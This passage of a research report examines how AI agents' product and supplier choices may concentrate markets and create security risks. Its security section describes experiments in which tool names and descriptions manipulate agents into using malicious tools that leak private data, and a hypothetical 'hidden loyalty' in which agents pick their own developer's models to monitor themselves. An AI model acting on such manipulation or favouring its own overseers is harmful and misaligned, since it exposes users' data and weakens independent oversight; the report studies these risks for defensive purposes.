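Microsoft builds Copilot into Office 365, Google builds Gemini into Android, and Meta builds Meta AI into WhatsApp. *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026) argues that no newcomer can match this distribution. Colville lists 29 Google products and 18 Microsoft ones, from Gmail to Windows, and shows that many of them feed their owner's assistant or steer users towards its other services. He fears that a dominant agent could charge sellers excessive commissions and favour its partners.

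ChatGPT's success is the best evidence that this advantage is not decisive. OpenAI owns no major phone system, office suite or messaging app, yet ChatGPT had far more users than Gemini in May 2026. Its lead could shrink, though, as agents come to depend on access to email, calendars and files, which Google and Microsoft control.

On WhatsApp, Meta went further than setting a default. PPC Land reports that in January 2026 Meta restricted other companies' AI chatbots from the interface businesses use to connect to WhatsApp, which left Meta AI as the only assistant there. In April, the European Commission found that new fees had much the same effect as the restriction. In June, it ordered Meta to restore access as an interim measure while it investigates whether Meta broke the law. Teresa Ribera, the commissioner responsible, said that "competition can be lost long before a final decision is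 adopted".

The order lets people reach a rival assistant in WhatsApp, but Meta AI remains built in. Google's search rivals were in a similar position, since anyone could switch to them but few did. Without that access, even users who preferred a rival assistant could not have used it in WhatsApp. The French competition authority has asked regulators to watch whether people can in practice choose agents other than the built-in ones.

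### Shops that block or admit agents

An agent also needs access to shops. In September 2026, Amazon banned Meta's agent Muse from its store, while Shopify, which provides software for online shops, let it in. *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* (Goswami, 2026) attributes the split to how retailers make money. Amazon shows shoppers ads and suggests extra products, and both depend on a person looking at the page.

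Amazon gave other reasons in an earlier dispute, when it sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser with an agent that can shop for its user. Amazon argued that Comet disguised itself as an ordinary browser and put customers' data at risk. It also argued that outside agents should identify themselves and respect a shop's decision to refuse them. Perplexity answered that people have a right to choose their own assistant and that Amazon was protecting its advertising business.

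Both explanations could be true. A shop has good reason to worry about unidentified software placing orders from customers' accounts. But that concern would more easily justify requiring agents to identify themselves and meet security standards than banning them completely. Amazon also has a lot to lose if an outside agent compares sellers itself, because fewer shoppers would then accept the offer in its Buy Box.

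The dispute still concerns a small part of online shopping. *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season* (Angelo, 2026) reports that agent traffic rose a hundredfold in the 45 days after the launch of Muse and another consumer agent, Instinct. The rise started from a very low level, and the figure comes from Cheq, a company that sells checks on such agents.

Bans like Amazon's also limit what an agent can recommend. If Muse can't access Amazon, it may send a shopper to a Shopify store that charges more for the same product. Auditors who record only the final pick could mistake this for a bias in the model, so they also need to record which shops the agent could search.

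## Economic models and recommender studies: does steering concentrate a market?

The search experiments suggest that many people would keep an agent even if its picks became somewhat worse. Economists have long studied advisers in a similar position, such as brokers and doctors who earn money from the companies whose products they recommend. Their models help predict when steering hurts buyers. The best evidence on whether steering also concentrates a market on a few suppliers comes from recommender systems, the software behind lists such as Amazon's "Customers who bought this also bought".

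### What steering costs the adviser

Inderst and Ottaviani (2011), in *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks*, model an adviser who recommends one of two products, A or B, to a customer who can't tell which is more suitable. The adviser thinks A is the better match with probability q. Each supplier pays a commission if its product sells. An unsuitable sale costs the adviser an amount w, which could be a fine, lost future business or simply a bad conscience. The adviser does better by recommending A when:

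*q > ½ − (commission from A − commission from B) ÷ 2w*

With equal commissions, the adviser recommends whichever product is more likely to suit the customer, so the threshold for recommending A is a 0.5 probability that A is the better match. If A pays $4 more and an unsuitable sale costs the adviser $10, the threshold drops to 0.5 − 4/20 = 0.3, so the adviser recommends A even when there is up to a 70% chance that B is the better match. If an unsuitable sale costs only $5, the threshold is 0.1. At $4 or less, the adviser always recommends A.

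For a model developer, w is mainly the future revenue it would lose from users who leave after a poor pick. This may be small if agent users resemble those in the search experiments. The formula describes the company's incentive rather than the model's reasoning, since models in the flight-booking tests did not consistently account for the size of the commission.

Commissions don't always distort advice. If both suppliers have the same costs, they end up paying the same commission and the two payments cancel out. A supplier with lower costs can afford to pay more, which shifts recommendations towards it and can make the market more efficient.

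The incentive created by ownership is harder for a rival to offset. A developer that owns A keeps the whole profit on each sale of A, so a rival with the same costs would have to give up its entire profit to match that incentive.

Disclosing commissions has mixed effects in this model. A customer who sees that A pays a high commission trusts a recommendation of A less and will pay less for A's product. Suppliers therefore cut their commissions, and the low-cost supplier cuts most. Inderst and Ottaviani find that this makes the market less efficient if the adviser cares a lot about suitability, because the low-cost supplier was already selling too little and now sells even less. If the adviser cares little, disclosure can help. The model assumes that customers understand the adviser's incentives, but many users of agents may not.

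The harm also depends on what the favoured supplier does with its advantage. In *A model of biased intermediation*, de Cornière and Taylor (2019) distinguish between congruence, where sellers and buyers gain from the same changes, and conflict, where one gains at the other's expense. Under congruence, the favoured seller has an incentive to offer a better deal than its rival, and buyers can be better off than with an unbiased adviser, but under conflict, bias harms buyers. In an earlier version of the paper, de Cornière and Taylor describe the favoured firm as investing more under congruence and charging higher prices under conflict.

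A database company that expects coding agents to send it many customers can spread the cost of improving its product over more sales. It could also raise prices, although an agent that looks for a free tier, as Claude Code did for the travel app, would limit the increase.

A shop's incentives may change too. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* points out that an agent repeats the same error across millions of purchases, which makes the error more profitable to exploit. The shop's ranking software and the sellers' listing tools can each learn to exploit it by trial and error, even if they have no agreement and nobody understands the error.

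Agents may also help buyers. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) notes that agents may search with less effort and know more about the products, both of which can increase competition. It also cites work by Dai and Koh showing that agents' distorted choices can lower prices enough to leave consumers better off despite the mistakes.

### Why accurate advice can leave some shoppers worse off

*Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) models a market with three products, of which A is the best, B is in the middle and C is the worst. A shop hosts two of them and earns a commission on their sales. Buyers compare only those two unless they use AI, which lets them reach all three. The AI is either an assistant that shortlists the best two for the buyer or an agent that picks the best one for the buyer to approve. It has no commercial bias and knows exactly how much each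 buyer values quality.

Buyers who compare two products themselves focus on whichever differs more in proportion, price or quality, and consistently give the other too little weight. The table uses invented prices to show what can result. Price differs more in both comparisons, so the buyer counts only 60% of each product's value.

| Comparison | Product | Value to buyer | Price | Gain as the buyer sees it | True gain |
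|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | A | $100 | $40 | $20 | $60 |
| Without AI | C | $20 | $5 | $7 | $15 |
| AI shortlist | A | $100 | $38 | $22 | $62 |
| AI shortlist | B | $70 | $15 | $27 | $55 |

Without AI, the buyer chooses A and gains $60. With an AI assistant, which correctly shortlists A and B, A is $2 cheaper. But B's low price looks attractive beside A's, so the buyer switches to B and gains only $55. Guo and colleagues call this the alignment paradox. The assistant ranked the products correctly but did not account for how the buyer would compare them.

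An agent that picks A directly avoids this error, and if prices stay fixed, it can't leave a buyer worse off. However, sellers may change their prices in response. In this model, buyers' excessive attention to price forces sellers to keep prices low. An agent that gives quality its full weight removes some of that pressure, so the seller of A may be able to charge more.

An assistant can also raise prices. B's seller charges everyone the same price, but the assistant shows B beside A to some buyers and beside C to others. To win buyers from C, the seller would have to cut its price for everyone. It may give up on those buyers instead, which leaves A with less price competition.

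The next table compares the shop's profit and buyers' total gain with what they would be if the same shop had no AI.

| Products the shop hosts | Assistant shortlists two | Agent picks one |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | Buyers gain, the shop loses | Any outcome, including gains for both |
| A and B | One side gains, or both | At most one side gains |

If the shop can choose, it generally does best among the AI options by hosting A and B and using the agent. But this can leave both the shop and its buyers worse off than they would be under the shop's best arrangement without AI.

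These results come from a simplified market with three products, no production costs and no new sellers, so they show what can happen but not how often.

*Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) cites a survey of 25,590 people in which 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks, but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase on its own. The second kind of AI in the model is still possible when shoppers insist on approving purchases, because a shopper who approves a single suggestion has let the agent choose the product.

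### More variety for each person, less for the market

A recommender system can introduce people to products they didn't know and still concentrate sales, if it introduces everyone to the same products. *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (Fleder and Hosanagar, 2009) shows how with a simple model of two products, X and Y. Without recommendations, 70% of buyers would choose X. The system always recommends whichever product has sold more so far, and half of buyers follow its recommendation.

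If X takes the lead, its share settles at 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 85%. If Y happens to sell better early on, the system recommends Y, and X's share settles at only 0.7 × 0.5 = 35%, so early luck can give the less popular product a lasting majority. In the model, X wins about 73% of the time.

The outcome is more extreme when more people follow the advice. If nine in ten buyers followed it, X would end with either 97% or 7% of sales. Agents that name a single supplier may come closer to this than a row of suggestions on a web page. But a language model doesn't update its preferences after every sale, so early luck would take longer to have an effect.

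Fleder and Hosanagar also simulated 50 buyers and 50 products, with recommender systems like those in shops. They measured concentration with the Gini index (higher means more concentrated). The table shows averages from 1,000 runs.

| What buyers see | Gini index | Different products bought per person |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | 0.72 | 1.67 |
| Products popular with similar buyers | 0.81 | 1.47 |
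| The same, but with bestsellers marked down | 0.74 | 1.83 |

In the third row, each person bought a wider range of products, yet sales became slightly more concentrated because people were discovering products that others had already bought.

A recommender's effect also depends on what it replaces. A list of the five bestselling products produced an index of 0.85, so replacing that list with either recommender would make sales less concentrated. Similarly, a coding agent might increase variety among programmers who would otherwise copy the most popular tutorial, and reduce it among those who would have compared several tools.

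*How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017) reports a recommender experiment that a large North American retailer ran on its Canadian website for two weeks in August 2013, with 1,138,238 users and 82,290 products. The retailer randomly assigned visitors to see no recommendations, products that similar shoppers had viewed, or products that similar shoppers had bought. The table shows how purchases were spread across subcategories such as speakers and desktop computers.

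| Share of purchases | No recommendations | Recommendations based on purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Top subcategory | 2.2% | 5.6% |
| Top five subcategories | 10.0% | 14.5% |
| Top quarter of subcategories | 81.5% | 84.0% |

Less popular subcategories sold more than they would have without recommendations, but popular ones gained more, so the less popular ones lost market share. Shoppers who bought anything bought 2.56 items on average with purchase-based recommendations and 2.44 without.

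The experiment gives weaker support to the idea that each person's choices widen. Shoppers bought across different subcategories more often. The five most popular subcategories each shared buyers with about 52 others on average, up from 36. But when Lee and Hosanagar measured how varied each person's purchases were, they found no consistent change, perhaps because most buyers bought only one item.

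Because the retailer assigned visitors at random, this is good evidence that recommendations can concentrate sales. But the effect was modest, and only about 2,000 people in the purchase-based group bought anything. The two-week experiment was too short to show whether concentration keeps growing as a system learns from sales it has influenced, and the system learned mostly from shoppers who had seen no recommendations.

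### How agents' picks become training data

For coding agents, the equivalent feedback is the loop that Ong described, in which code containing agents' picks helps to train the next model.

AI already wrote a substantial share of new code two years ago. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) cites Google's figure that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code in October 2024. It also cites an estimate by Daniotti and colleagues that AI generated 29% to 30% of the Python functions US contributors published on GitHub at the end of that year. The share is probably much higher now, but these figures don't show who chose the tools.

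A simple calculation shows when this loop would concentrate a market. Let a be the fraction of choices that agents make:

*tool's next share = (1 − a) × share of people's choices + a × share of agents' choices*

Suppose people choose a tool 40% of the time and agents make 30% of all choices. If agents only reproduce the tool's share of recent code, the feedback loop does not raise the tool's long-run share above 40%. A tool that starts at 60% falls to 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 60 = 46% in the next round, and then moves closer to 40%.

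If agents instead pick the tool 90% of the time, its share rises to 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 90 = 55%. It stays there as long as people's preferences don't change. But if people choose the tool in proportion to its current market share, that share rises from 40% to 55%, then to 65.5% and 72.9%, and approaches 90%.

A runaway loop therefore needs agents that exaggerate a tool's lead and people who follow the market. The tests of popularity bias in single models provide some evidence that agents exaggerate the lead. There is less evidence that people follow the market, though it is plausible. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz) reports a field experiment on Spotify in which personalised recommendations also appeared to change what people listened to in parts of the app that the experiment had not altered. Programmers might likewise keep using a tool that an agent first chose for them.

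*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* describes a related problem for new tools. Programmers who work through an AI seem to have less direct contact with the open-source projects behind their software. Many projects depend on that contact for income, so a new project may struggle to fund its development even if agents use it.

Several things can break the loop:

- **Web search.** This helps only if the agent looks beyond the suppliers it already knows.
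- **Fresh training material.** A developer can give recent code more weight, or leave out code that agents wrote. Claude Code's switch from Prisma to Drizzle shows that a new model can drop an established favourite.
- **A clearly better newcomer.** If a new tool is good enough, programmers will ask for it by name, and their projects will add examples of it to later training data.

Each additional exposure may also have less effect. In the extra-training experiment by Blankenstein and colleagues, most of the increase came in the first third of training. If large models behave similarly, a tool that is already common would gain little from appearing more often.

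A new model can also replace one favourite with another without making the market less concentrated. In the mock shop of *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its preference from the bottom row of the page to the top. A market that depends on such an agent could stay highly concentrated and still have a different leader after each release. That is better for newcomers than a permanent leader, but it makes sales very hard for suppliers to predict.

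### Agreement between agents

How far agents concentrate a market also depends on whether they favour the same supplier. Suppose four suppliers hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market. The Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared percentage shares, is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000.

If agents take over 30% of choices and split them 90%, 5%, 3% and 2% among the suppliers, while people choose as before, the first supplier's share becomes 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 90 = 55%. The index rises to about 3,811.

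In the last column of the table, half of the agents' choices go through a second agent. It is as biased as the first but favors the second supplier, giving it 90% and the first supplier 5%.

| | No agents | One agent | Two agents that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| First supplier | 40% | 55% | 42.25% |
| Second supplier | 30% | 22.5% | 35.25% |
| Third supplier | 20% | 14.9% | 14.9% |
| Fourth supplier | 10% | 7.6% | 7.6% |
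| Herfindahl index | 3,000 | 3,811 | 3,307 |

When the two agents disagree, the increase in concentration is more than 60% smaller, even though neither agent is less biased. Whether agents agree therefore matters as much as how biased each one is. Agreement also affects security, because a flaw in a component that every agent favours would reach more software.

The smaller suppliers gain nothing from this disagreement, because both agents neglect them equally, and they need an agent that favours them. If four equally popular agents each gave a different supplier 90% of their picks and split the rest evenly, the index would fall to 2,745, lower than with no agents. But the index measures only how spread out sales are. Users might still be badly served, since each would mostly get their own agent's favourite, whether or not it was the right product for them.

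Disagreement also has less effect if most people use the same agent. If the second agent in the example handled a quarter of the agents' choices instead of half, the index would be about 3,478.

Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all picked the same tool in only 42% of Armature's comparisons. Testing one agent at a time can't show the agents' combined effect on the market, which also depends on how many people use each agent and how often they accept its picks.

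No study has yet shown that AI agents have changed suppliers' market shares. The audits record what agents pick in test projects, the mock shops involve no real sales, and the retail experiment tested recommendation lists from 2013. Agents reportedly choose Vercel about as often as people do, which is some evidence against a large effect so far.

A shop could repeat the retail experiment by randomly giving some customers an agent and others an ordinary list of products. This would show how the agent changes purchases at current prices. It would miss much of the effect on prices, because sellers usually charge both groups the same amount. It also would not show what happens when agents' picks enter the training data for later models. To measure those effects, researchers would need to compare whole markets over several years, including some where people rarely use agents.

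## Security and safety consequences

If most agents pick the same component, a flaw in it reaches most of the software they build. Agents can also pick packages that don't exist or versions with known flaws, and outsiders can manipulate agents into picking a particular tool. More speculatively, an agent might favour its own developer's products when it chooses the AI systems and security tools meant to monitor it.

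### One flaw in many places

The programming language PHP runs about 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026, the PHP project released fixes for two critical flaws that could, under the right conditions, let an attacker with no account run code on a server (PHP Foundation, *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security*, 2026). In one, a request that hit PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment could leave behind half-finished data that PHP later treated as valid. The two flaws, known as PHP2Shell, had been in the code for more than ten years (Whittaker, *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, 2026).

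The damage seems to have been much smaller than PHP's wide use would suggest. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October and says they became widespread soon after the fixes came out. But the flaws were hard to exploit, and the biggest web hosts had received the fixes early. In the second week, the security writer Adrian Sanabria had seen attacks on decoy servers but no evidence of real breaches. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports much the same. By December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was asking whether the industry had overreacted.

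AI agents did not make PHP common. Sanabria notes that it also runs inside home routers, storage devices and office equipment whose web interfaces date from 2000 to 2015. The case shows how many systems one flaw can affect, but not whether agents make such cases more likely. They would do so only if they concentrated software on fewer components than people do, and no study has yet shown this.

PHP only partly supports the common defence of popular components, that more people check and repair them. Researchers had found the underlying bugs in 2024, but nobody fixed them because they did not seem exploitable. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the maintainers knew of the issue. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes the people who handle security for PHP's core as a small group of volunteers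 and contractors with limited time. In November, PHP patched seven more critical flaws, one of which came from an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

On the other hand, PHP's importance is probably why the security firm Calif used AI to look for a working attack and reported it privately. One set of fixes then covered every PHP user. If a little-used library had the same kind of flaw, an attacker might be the only person who ever looked for it.

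Concentration on one component can make security failures rarer but larger. Suppose, for illustration, that any component has a 5% chance each year of turning out to have a critical flaw. If every application uses the same component, all of them are exposed in one year out of 20 on average, and none are in the other 19. If applications are spread evenly over ten components with independent flaws, the average exposure is still 5% of applications a year. But at least one flaw appears in about 40% of years (1 − 0.95^10), usually exposing a tenth of applications, and a year in which all ten components have critical flaws is practically impossible.

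If the extra attention that a popular component gets halves its risk of a serious vulnerability, concentration also halves average exposure, but a year with such a vulnerability is just as bad. Whether that is better overall depends on how well users cope when they all have to patch at once. In October 2026 they coped fairly well, with some luck.

Agents could also spread a flaw without a shared package. In Ong and Vikati's Python project, Claude Code wrote the login system from scratch every time. If it tends to make the same mistake in such code, thousands of applications could have the same weakness, with no package to update and no list of who is affected. Amplifying has run 33 exploit tests on code that Claude Code and Codex wrote for six tasks whose instructions didn't specify the security settings. Repeating such tests over many runs would show whether the agents keep making the same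 mistakes.

### Invented packages

Language models sometimes name packages that don't exist. In an attack called slopsquatting, someone registers such a name and uploads malicious code under it, so anyone who follows the model's suggestion installs that code. In a 2025 study, Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open models.

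Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. He checked the package names they suggested against PyPI and npm, the public registries for Python and JavaScript packages. The share of invented names ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model, had a rate of 4.8%, so the large gap between open and commercial models had disappeared, at least among leading models. The lowest rate was the same as in the older study, where GPT-4 Turbo also scored 3.6%.

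Such rates depend heavily on the counting method. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave figures about a quarter higher, mainly because some real Python packages have a different name in code, and he had counted those names as invented.

All five models invented 104 of the same names. An attacker who registered one of these could reach users of several companies' models, although the registries' rules block some of the names. Few people seem to have tried this so far. Of the 2,282 invented names, 25 were registered within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. If registered names come up as often as the rest, roughly one package mention in 2,000 would be of an invented name that somebody has since registered (about 4.5% × 1.1%). Many of those registrations may be harmless, because researchers and defenders also register names. The models also suggested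 at least 23 other names that had hosted malware before the test, although the registries had removed the malware.

Churilov's list of shared names was also public by accident for six months. Someone registered about 1% of the names on it, the same share as for names he had not published. This is only mildly reassuring, because the study was so small that it would probably have missed any rise to less than about 10%.

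These models answered single prompts and could not look anything up. An agent that tries to install a missing package gets an error and can correct itself, which should prevent most of the harm. But if an attacker has already registered the name, the installation succeeds and the agent gets no error. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the names invented by small models, of the kind people run on their own computers, already existed on PyPI as low-quality or lookalike packages. An agent that only checks whether a package exists would accept them. The test included prompts designed to bait the models into errors, and the models invented far fewer names on routine tasks.

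### Outdated and vulnerable versions

An agent can also pick an old version of a real package. The evidence for this is more recent and covers complete agents. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) gave 60 tasks to Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, and to OpenCode, running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The tasks asked for a feature without naming a package. The table shows how many of the runs that used the expected package declared a version that ruled out the latest release.

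| Source of the package | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| Go modules | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| npm (JavaScript) | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| PyPI (Python) | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |
| Total | 42 of 146 (29%) | 54 of 139 (39%) |

Whether an agent chooses an outdated version depends mostly on whether it looked the version up. For JavaScript and Python, agents normally use an install command that fetches the latest release. GitHub Actions, which tests and publishes code automatically, has no such command, so Claude Code and OpenCode both wrote version numbers from memory. They asked for version 4 of one common component when version 7 was out. For Java, Claude Code checked the registry in 24 of 30 runs and OpenCode in 14.

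The totals make the problem look more general than it is. Without GitHub Actions, the rates fall to 10% for Claude Code and 22% for OpenCode. GitHub Actions still matters because Claude Code chose it for almost every project in Ong and Vikati's audit.

An old version can still be safe. Sharma and colleagues did not check whether the versions had known flaws, and some of the choices were sensible, such as an older release of Kotlin for a project that had to run on an old version of Java. The newest release can be riskier if an attacker has just tampered with it, which is one reason some teams wait a few days before updating. People also use outdated packages. Sharma and colleagues cite a study in which 81.5% of systems kept them. But human projects usually become outdated over time, while an agent's project may be outdated from the start.

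In *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026) collected changes that coding agents and people had proposed to 2,807 popular GitHub projects. They checked each added or updated package against the vulnerabilities publicly known at the time.

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 33,596 | 6,618 |
| Changes to packages, including removals | 53,277 | 63,785 |
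| Packages added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Of these, with a known vulnerability | 924 (2.5%) | 659 (1.6%) |
| Changes that fixed a known vulnerability | 826 | 1,975 |
| Net effect (fixed minus introduced) | −98 | +1,316 |

When agents chose a vulnerable version, a safe one was available 87% of the time. Fixing the problem required moving to a new major version, which often breaks existing code, in 37% of the agents' cases and 13% of people's. This is consistent with agents recalling old versions from their training data.

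The net figures make the comparison with people look much stronger than it is. People's proposals changed almost ten packages each on average and agents' fewer than two, so the two groups were clearly doing different work. Many of the human proposals may have been maintenance meant to fix vulnerabilities, which would explain most of the difference in fixes. People introduced more vulnerable packages per proposal than agents did, and slightly more critical vulnerabilities in total, 305 against 290. Singla and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks may not be comparable. The study does show that agents put known-vulnerable versions into real proposals at a low but steady rate. It came out in January 2026, so all of its agents are older than the ones Sharma and colleagues tested.

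### Manipulation by outsiders

The risks so far do not require an attacker to influence the agent's choice, but a dishonest supplier can influence it deliberately. Agents choose tools partly by reading text that suppliers write, and *BiasBusters* showed that swapping two services' descriptions can shift many of a model's picks. Exploiting this weakness goes further than honestly rewriting product listings, which usually brought sellers small gains.

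In experiments, attackers have strongly influenced which tools agents choose. *ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports that an outsider who controls only a tool's name and description can shift agents from choosing fairly evenly among tools to choosing that one far more than the others. The attack also worked on agents that had not been used to prepare it. Mo, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Attractive Metadata Attack*, got agents to use a malicious tool in more than four fifths of attempts across ten simulated settings. The agents leaked private data but still completed the user's task almost as well as before, so a user who judged only by the result would probably notice nothing. Warnings in the agents' instructions did not stop the attack.

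Coding agents have similar weaknesses. Sharma and colleagues cite experiments in which altered setup documents or malicious skills led agents to install packages an attacker had chosen. Vendors already encourage programmers to add skills and instruction files to their projects, so agents are reading more text from outsiders.

These attacks will probably work less well in practice. *ToolFlood* (2026) notes that attacks can lose effectiveness when the target model differs from the one the attacker prepared them on. This is consistent with the *ToolTweak* result, since an attack can carry over to another model and still lose some of its strength, but it makes attacks on a frequently updated product less reliable. An attacker also has to get the tool in front of the agent, so someone who connects an agent to five tools from well-known companies is much less exposed than someone whose agent searches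 an open catalogue. As with rewritten product listings, the gains would partly cancel out if many suppliers used the same tricks.

The harm depends on what the tool is allowed to do. A manipulated choice between two legitimate weather services does the user little harm, but a malicious tool with access to email or passwords could do serious damage. The experiments measure how often an attack succeeds once it is in place, but not how many attackers are trying.

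### Agents that choose their own overseers

A model has a hidden loyalty if it serves someone's interests, such as its developer's, without telling the user. In most of the cases so far, the user would pay more or get a worse product as a result. A hidden loyalty would matter more when the agent helps set up other AI systems. A company might ask a coding agent to build a customer service assistant, choose the model that runs it, and add a second model to check its answers and flag problems. If the agent picks its own developer's models for both roles, the same company supplies the assistant's model and the model that checks it.

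Catal and colleagues measured part of this. Seven of the 20 VIBench scenarios involve these services: language models, a platform for running them, content screening, password storage, encryption key management, performance monitoring and logging. In 18 of the 20 agentic projects, one of the later files also screens text for unsafe content. The models' overall preference for their own developer, which reached 39 points, therefore includes choices about these services. The published results are averages over all scenarios, so they don't show whether the preference is stronger or weaker for these services. The data are public, so other researchers could work it out.

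At least one OpenAI model prefers its developer's own AI, though a closely related model may not. The closest existing measure of this preference comes from counting OpenAI's services, which are mostly AI models, separately from Microsoft's, which include databases and storage. In agentic work, GPT-5.4 Mini used OpenAI's services 15 percentage points more often than the control models did. For the larger GPT-5.4, the difference was only two points, which could be chance.

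The remaining concerns rest on argument. The first is whether a monitor is independent of the agent it checks. Models from one company learn from similar data and may share blind spots, so a monitor from the same family as the agent could miss its errors. Evidence that models rate their own work too highly makes this plausible. A customer would also depend on one supplier to run its system, check it and keep the records of what went wrong.

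A second concern is that agents could concentrate power. If they handle much of the world's software, even a modest preference for their developer's models and monitors could gradually give a few companies control over systems that other organisations think they run themselves, without anyone intending it. This preference would also make it harder to detect a loyalty that a developer, or someone inside it, had deliberately trained into a model, because a suspicious choice would look like the usual bias.

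A sceptic would reply that companies don't let a coding agent choose their security supplier, because they have budgets, approved lists, existing contracts and staff who review purchases. A supplier's name is also easy to find in code. In VIBench, when the researchers fixed the supplier for the first file, the models kept it in about 85% of the other files that did the same kind of job, so a company that states its choice will mostly get it. The developer's own monitor may even be the best one available, since the developer knows its model's weaknesses best. The screening services in VIBench check text for abuse or unsafe content and don't supervise the coding agent, so the benchmark contains no case of a model choosing its own monitor.

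This reply is strong for large companies buying a major product, but weaker for small companies with no purchasing department and for minor choices that never reach one. In the same VIBench test, the models kept the fixed supplier in only 60% to 65% of the later files, which did unrelated jobs such as screening and summarising. A reviewer who approves the main cloud supplier may not check which model an agent called to screen messages. In the user study by Zhang and colleagues, most participants did not notice that a service had been replaced in code they were looking at.

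A fairly simple experiment could test directly whether coding agents favor their own developer's products. Researchers could ask agents from several developers to add an independent monitor to a system that already runs on a particular model, then measure how much more often each agent picks its own developer's product than control models do. A second version could require the monitor to come from a different company, which would show whether agents follow the rule when doing so would lose their developer a sale.

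### Which risk has the best evidence

The risk with the strongest evidence is that agents make bad choices, such as picking outdated versions of software. Researchers have observed such choices in current agents and in proposals to real projects, although nobody has traced a serious breach to one. Manipulation of agents ranks second. Several research teams have produced large effects under controlled conditions, but only in simulations and without measuring how common such attacks are. The potential harm from manipulation is probably greater than from an outdated version, so it may deserve more attention than its rank implies.

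The risk from shared components ranks third. The danger of a widespread flaw is better documented than anything else here, but agents' role in it is still a prediction. A ranking by potential damage could reasonably put this risk second. Hidden loyalty in the choice of overseers ranks last by a clear margin, because the only step that has been measured is models' preference for their developer's products, which varies a lot between models.

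## Remedies that have been tested or proposed

The most direct way to correct a model's biased choices is to take the final choice away from it. Blankenstein and colleagues tried this with GPT-4.1 mini and groups of equivalent online services. A smaller model, Qwen3-14B, first read the request and listed every service that could handle it. A program then picked one at random and gave GPT-4.1 mini only that service.

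Bias, measured by how far the picks are from an even split, fell from 0.34 to 0.11 for services and from 0.42 to 0.08 for list positions.

The method depends on how well the filter identifies suitable services. The researchers tested the filter on 1,000 requests, each with eight services, of which two to five were suitable. Of the services it let through, 99.6% were suitable, so it would rarely give a user the wrong kind of tool. But it left out 11% of the suitable ones. When only two services were suitable, it dropped one of them in 137 of 300 cases, which left no random choice to make. If a filter regularly drops the same supplier, the bias remains in the filter, where it is harder to see.

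Blankenstein and colleagues expect no loss of performance, but they did not measure whether the agent still completed its tasks. GPT-4.1 mini continued to underuse one weather service after the correction, perhaps because it had trouble using that service. If so, the correction could reduce performance, because a random draw would still send users there.

Random choice also ignores differences in price and quality among the services that pass the filter. If one of five suitable databases costs half as much as the others, four in five users get a more expensive one. Random choice makes more sense as a tiebreaker, after the agent has compared price and reliability. In an open marketplace, a supplier could cheat by listing the same service under three names. A coding agent should choose at random only once per project, or it might spread one application across several clouds.

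Simpler adjustments did less. Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, from 0 to 2 reduced GPT-3.5's combined bias only from 0.350 to 0.285. Rewording the system prompt changed which services the model favoured but did not remove the bias.

### Asking for fairness and naming a supplier

Zhang and colleagues tested what users can achieve by adding an instruction to the prompt. They used 20 requests for new code and 200 requests to change code that already used a particular service. The table shows their published results averaged over seven models, all from 2024 or earlier. A higher Gini index means the models' choices were concentrated on fewer suppliers.

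| Added instruction | User's supplier replaced | Gini index in new code |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 0.86 |
| Answer fairly and objectively | 43.6% | 0.87 |
| Think step by step | 26.8% | 0.87 |
| Write several versions with different services | not tested | 0.76 |
| Do not change the service | 19.9% | not tested |
| Use this named service | 10.0% | not tested |

The starting rate of 29.9% is high because the researchers chose many prompts that had led models to replace the user's supplier. Across their full set of prompts, the rate was 2%.

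Asking for fairness made all seven models replace the user's chosen supplier more often. The request may prompt a model to reconsider a choice the user had already made, though the experiment didn't test this explanation.

Naming the supplier worked best, with replacement rates from 3% for Llama 3.1 to 15% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. If the starting rate comes from the same runs that identified the troublesome prompts, part of the improvement may be an artefact, because some of those prompts would have caused fewer replacements on a second try anyway. That would not explain why naming the supplier worked better than asking for fairness, because both results come from new runs.

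In new code, only asking for several versions made the model's choices more varied. This takes a lot of work, since the model has to write five programs and the user still has to pick one.

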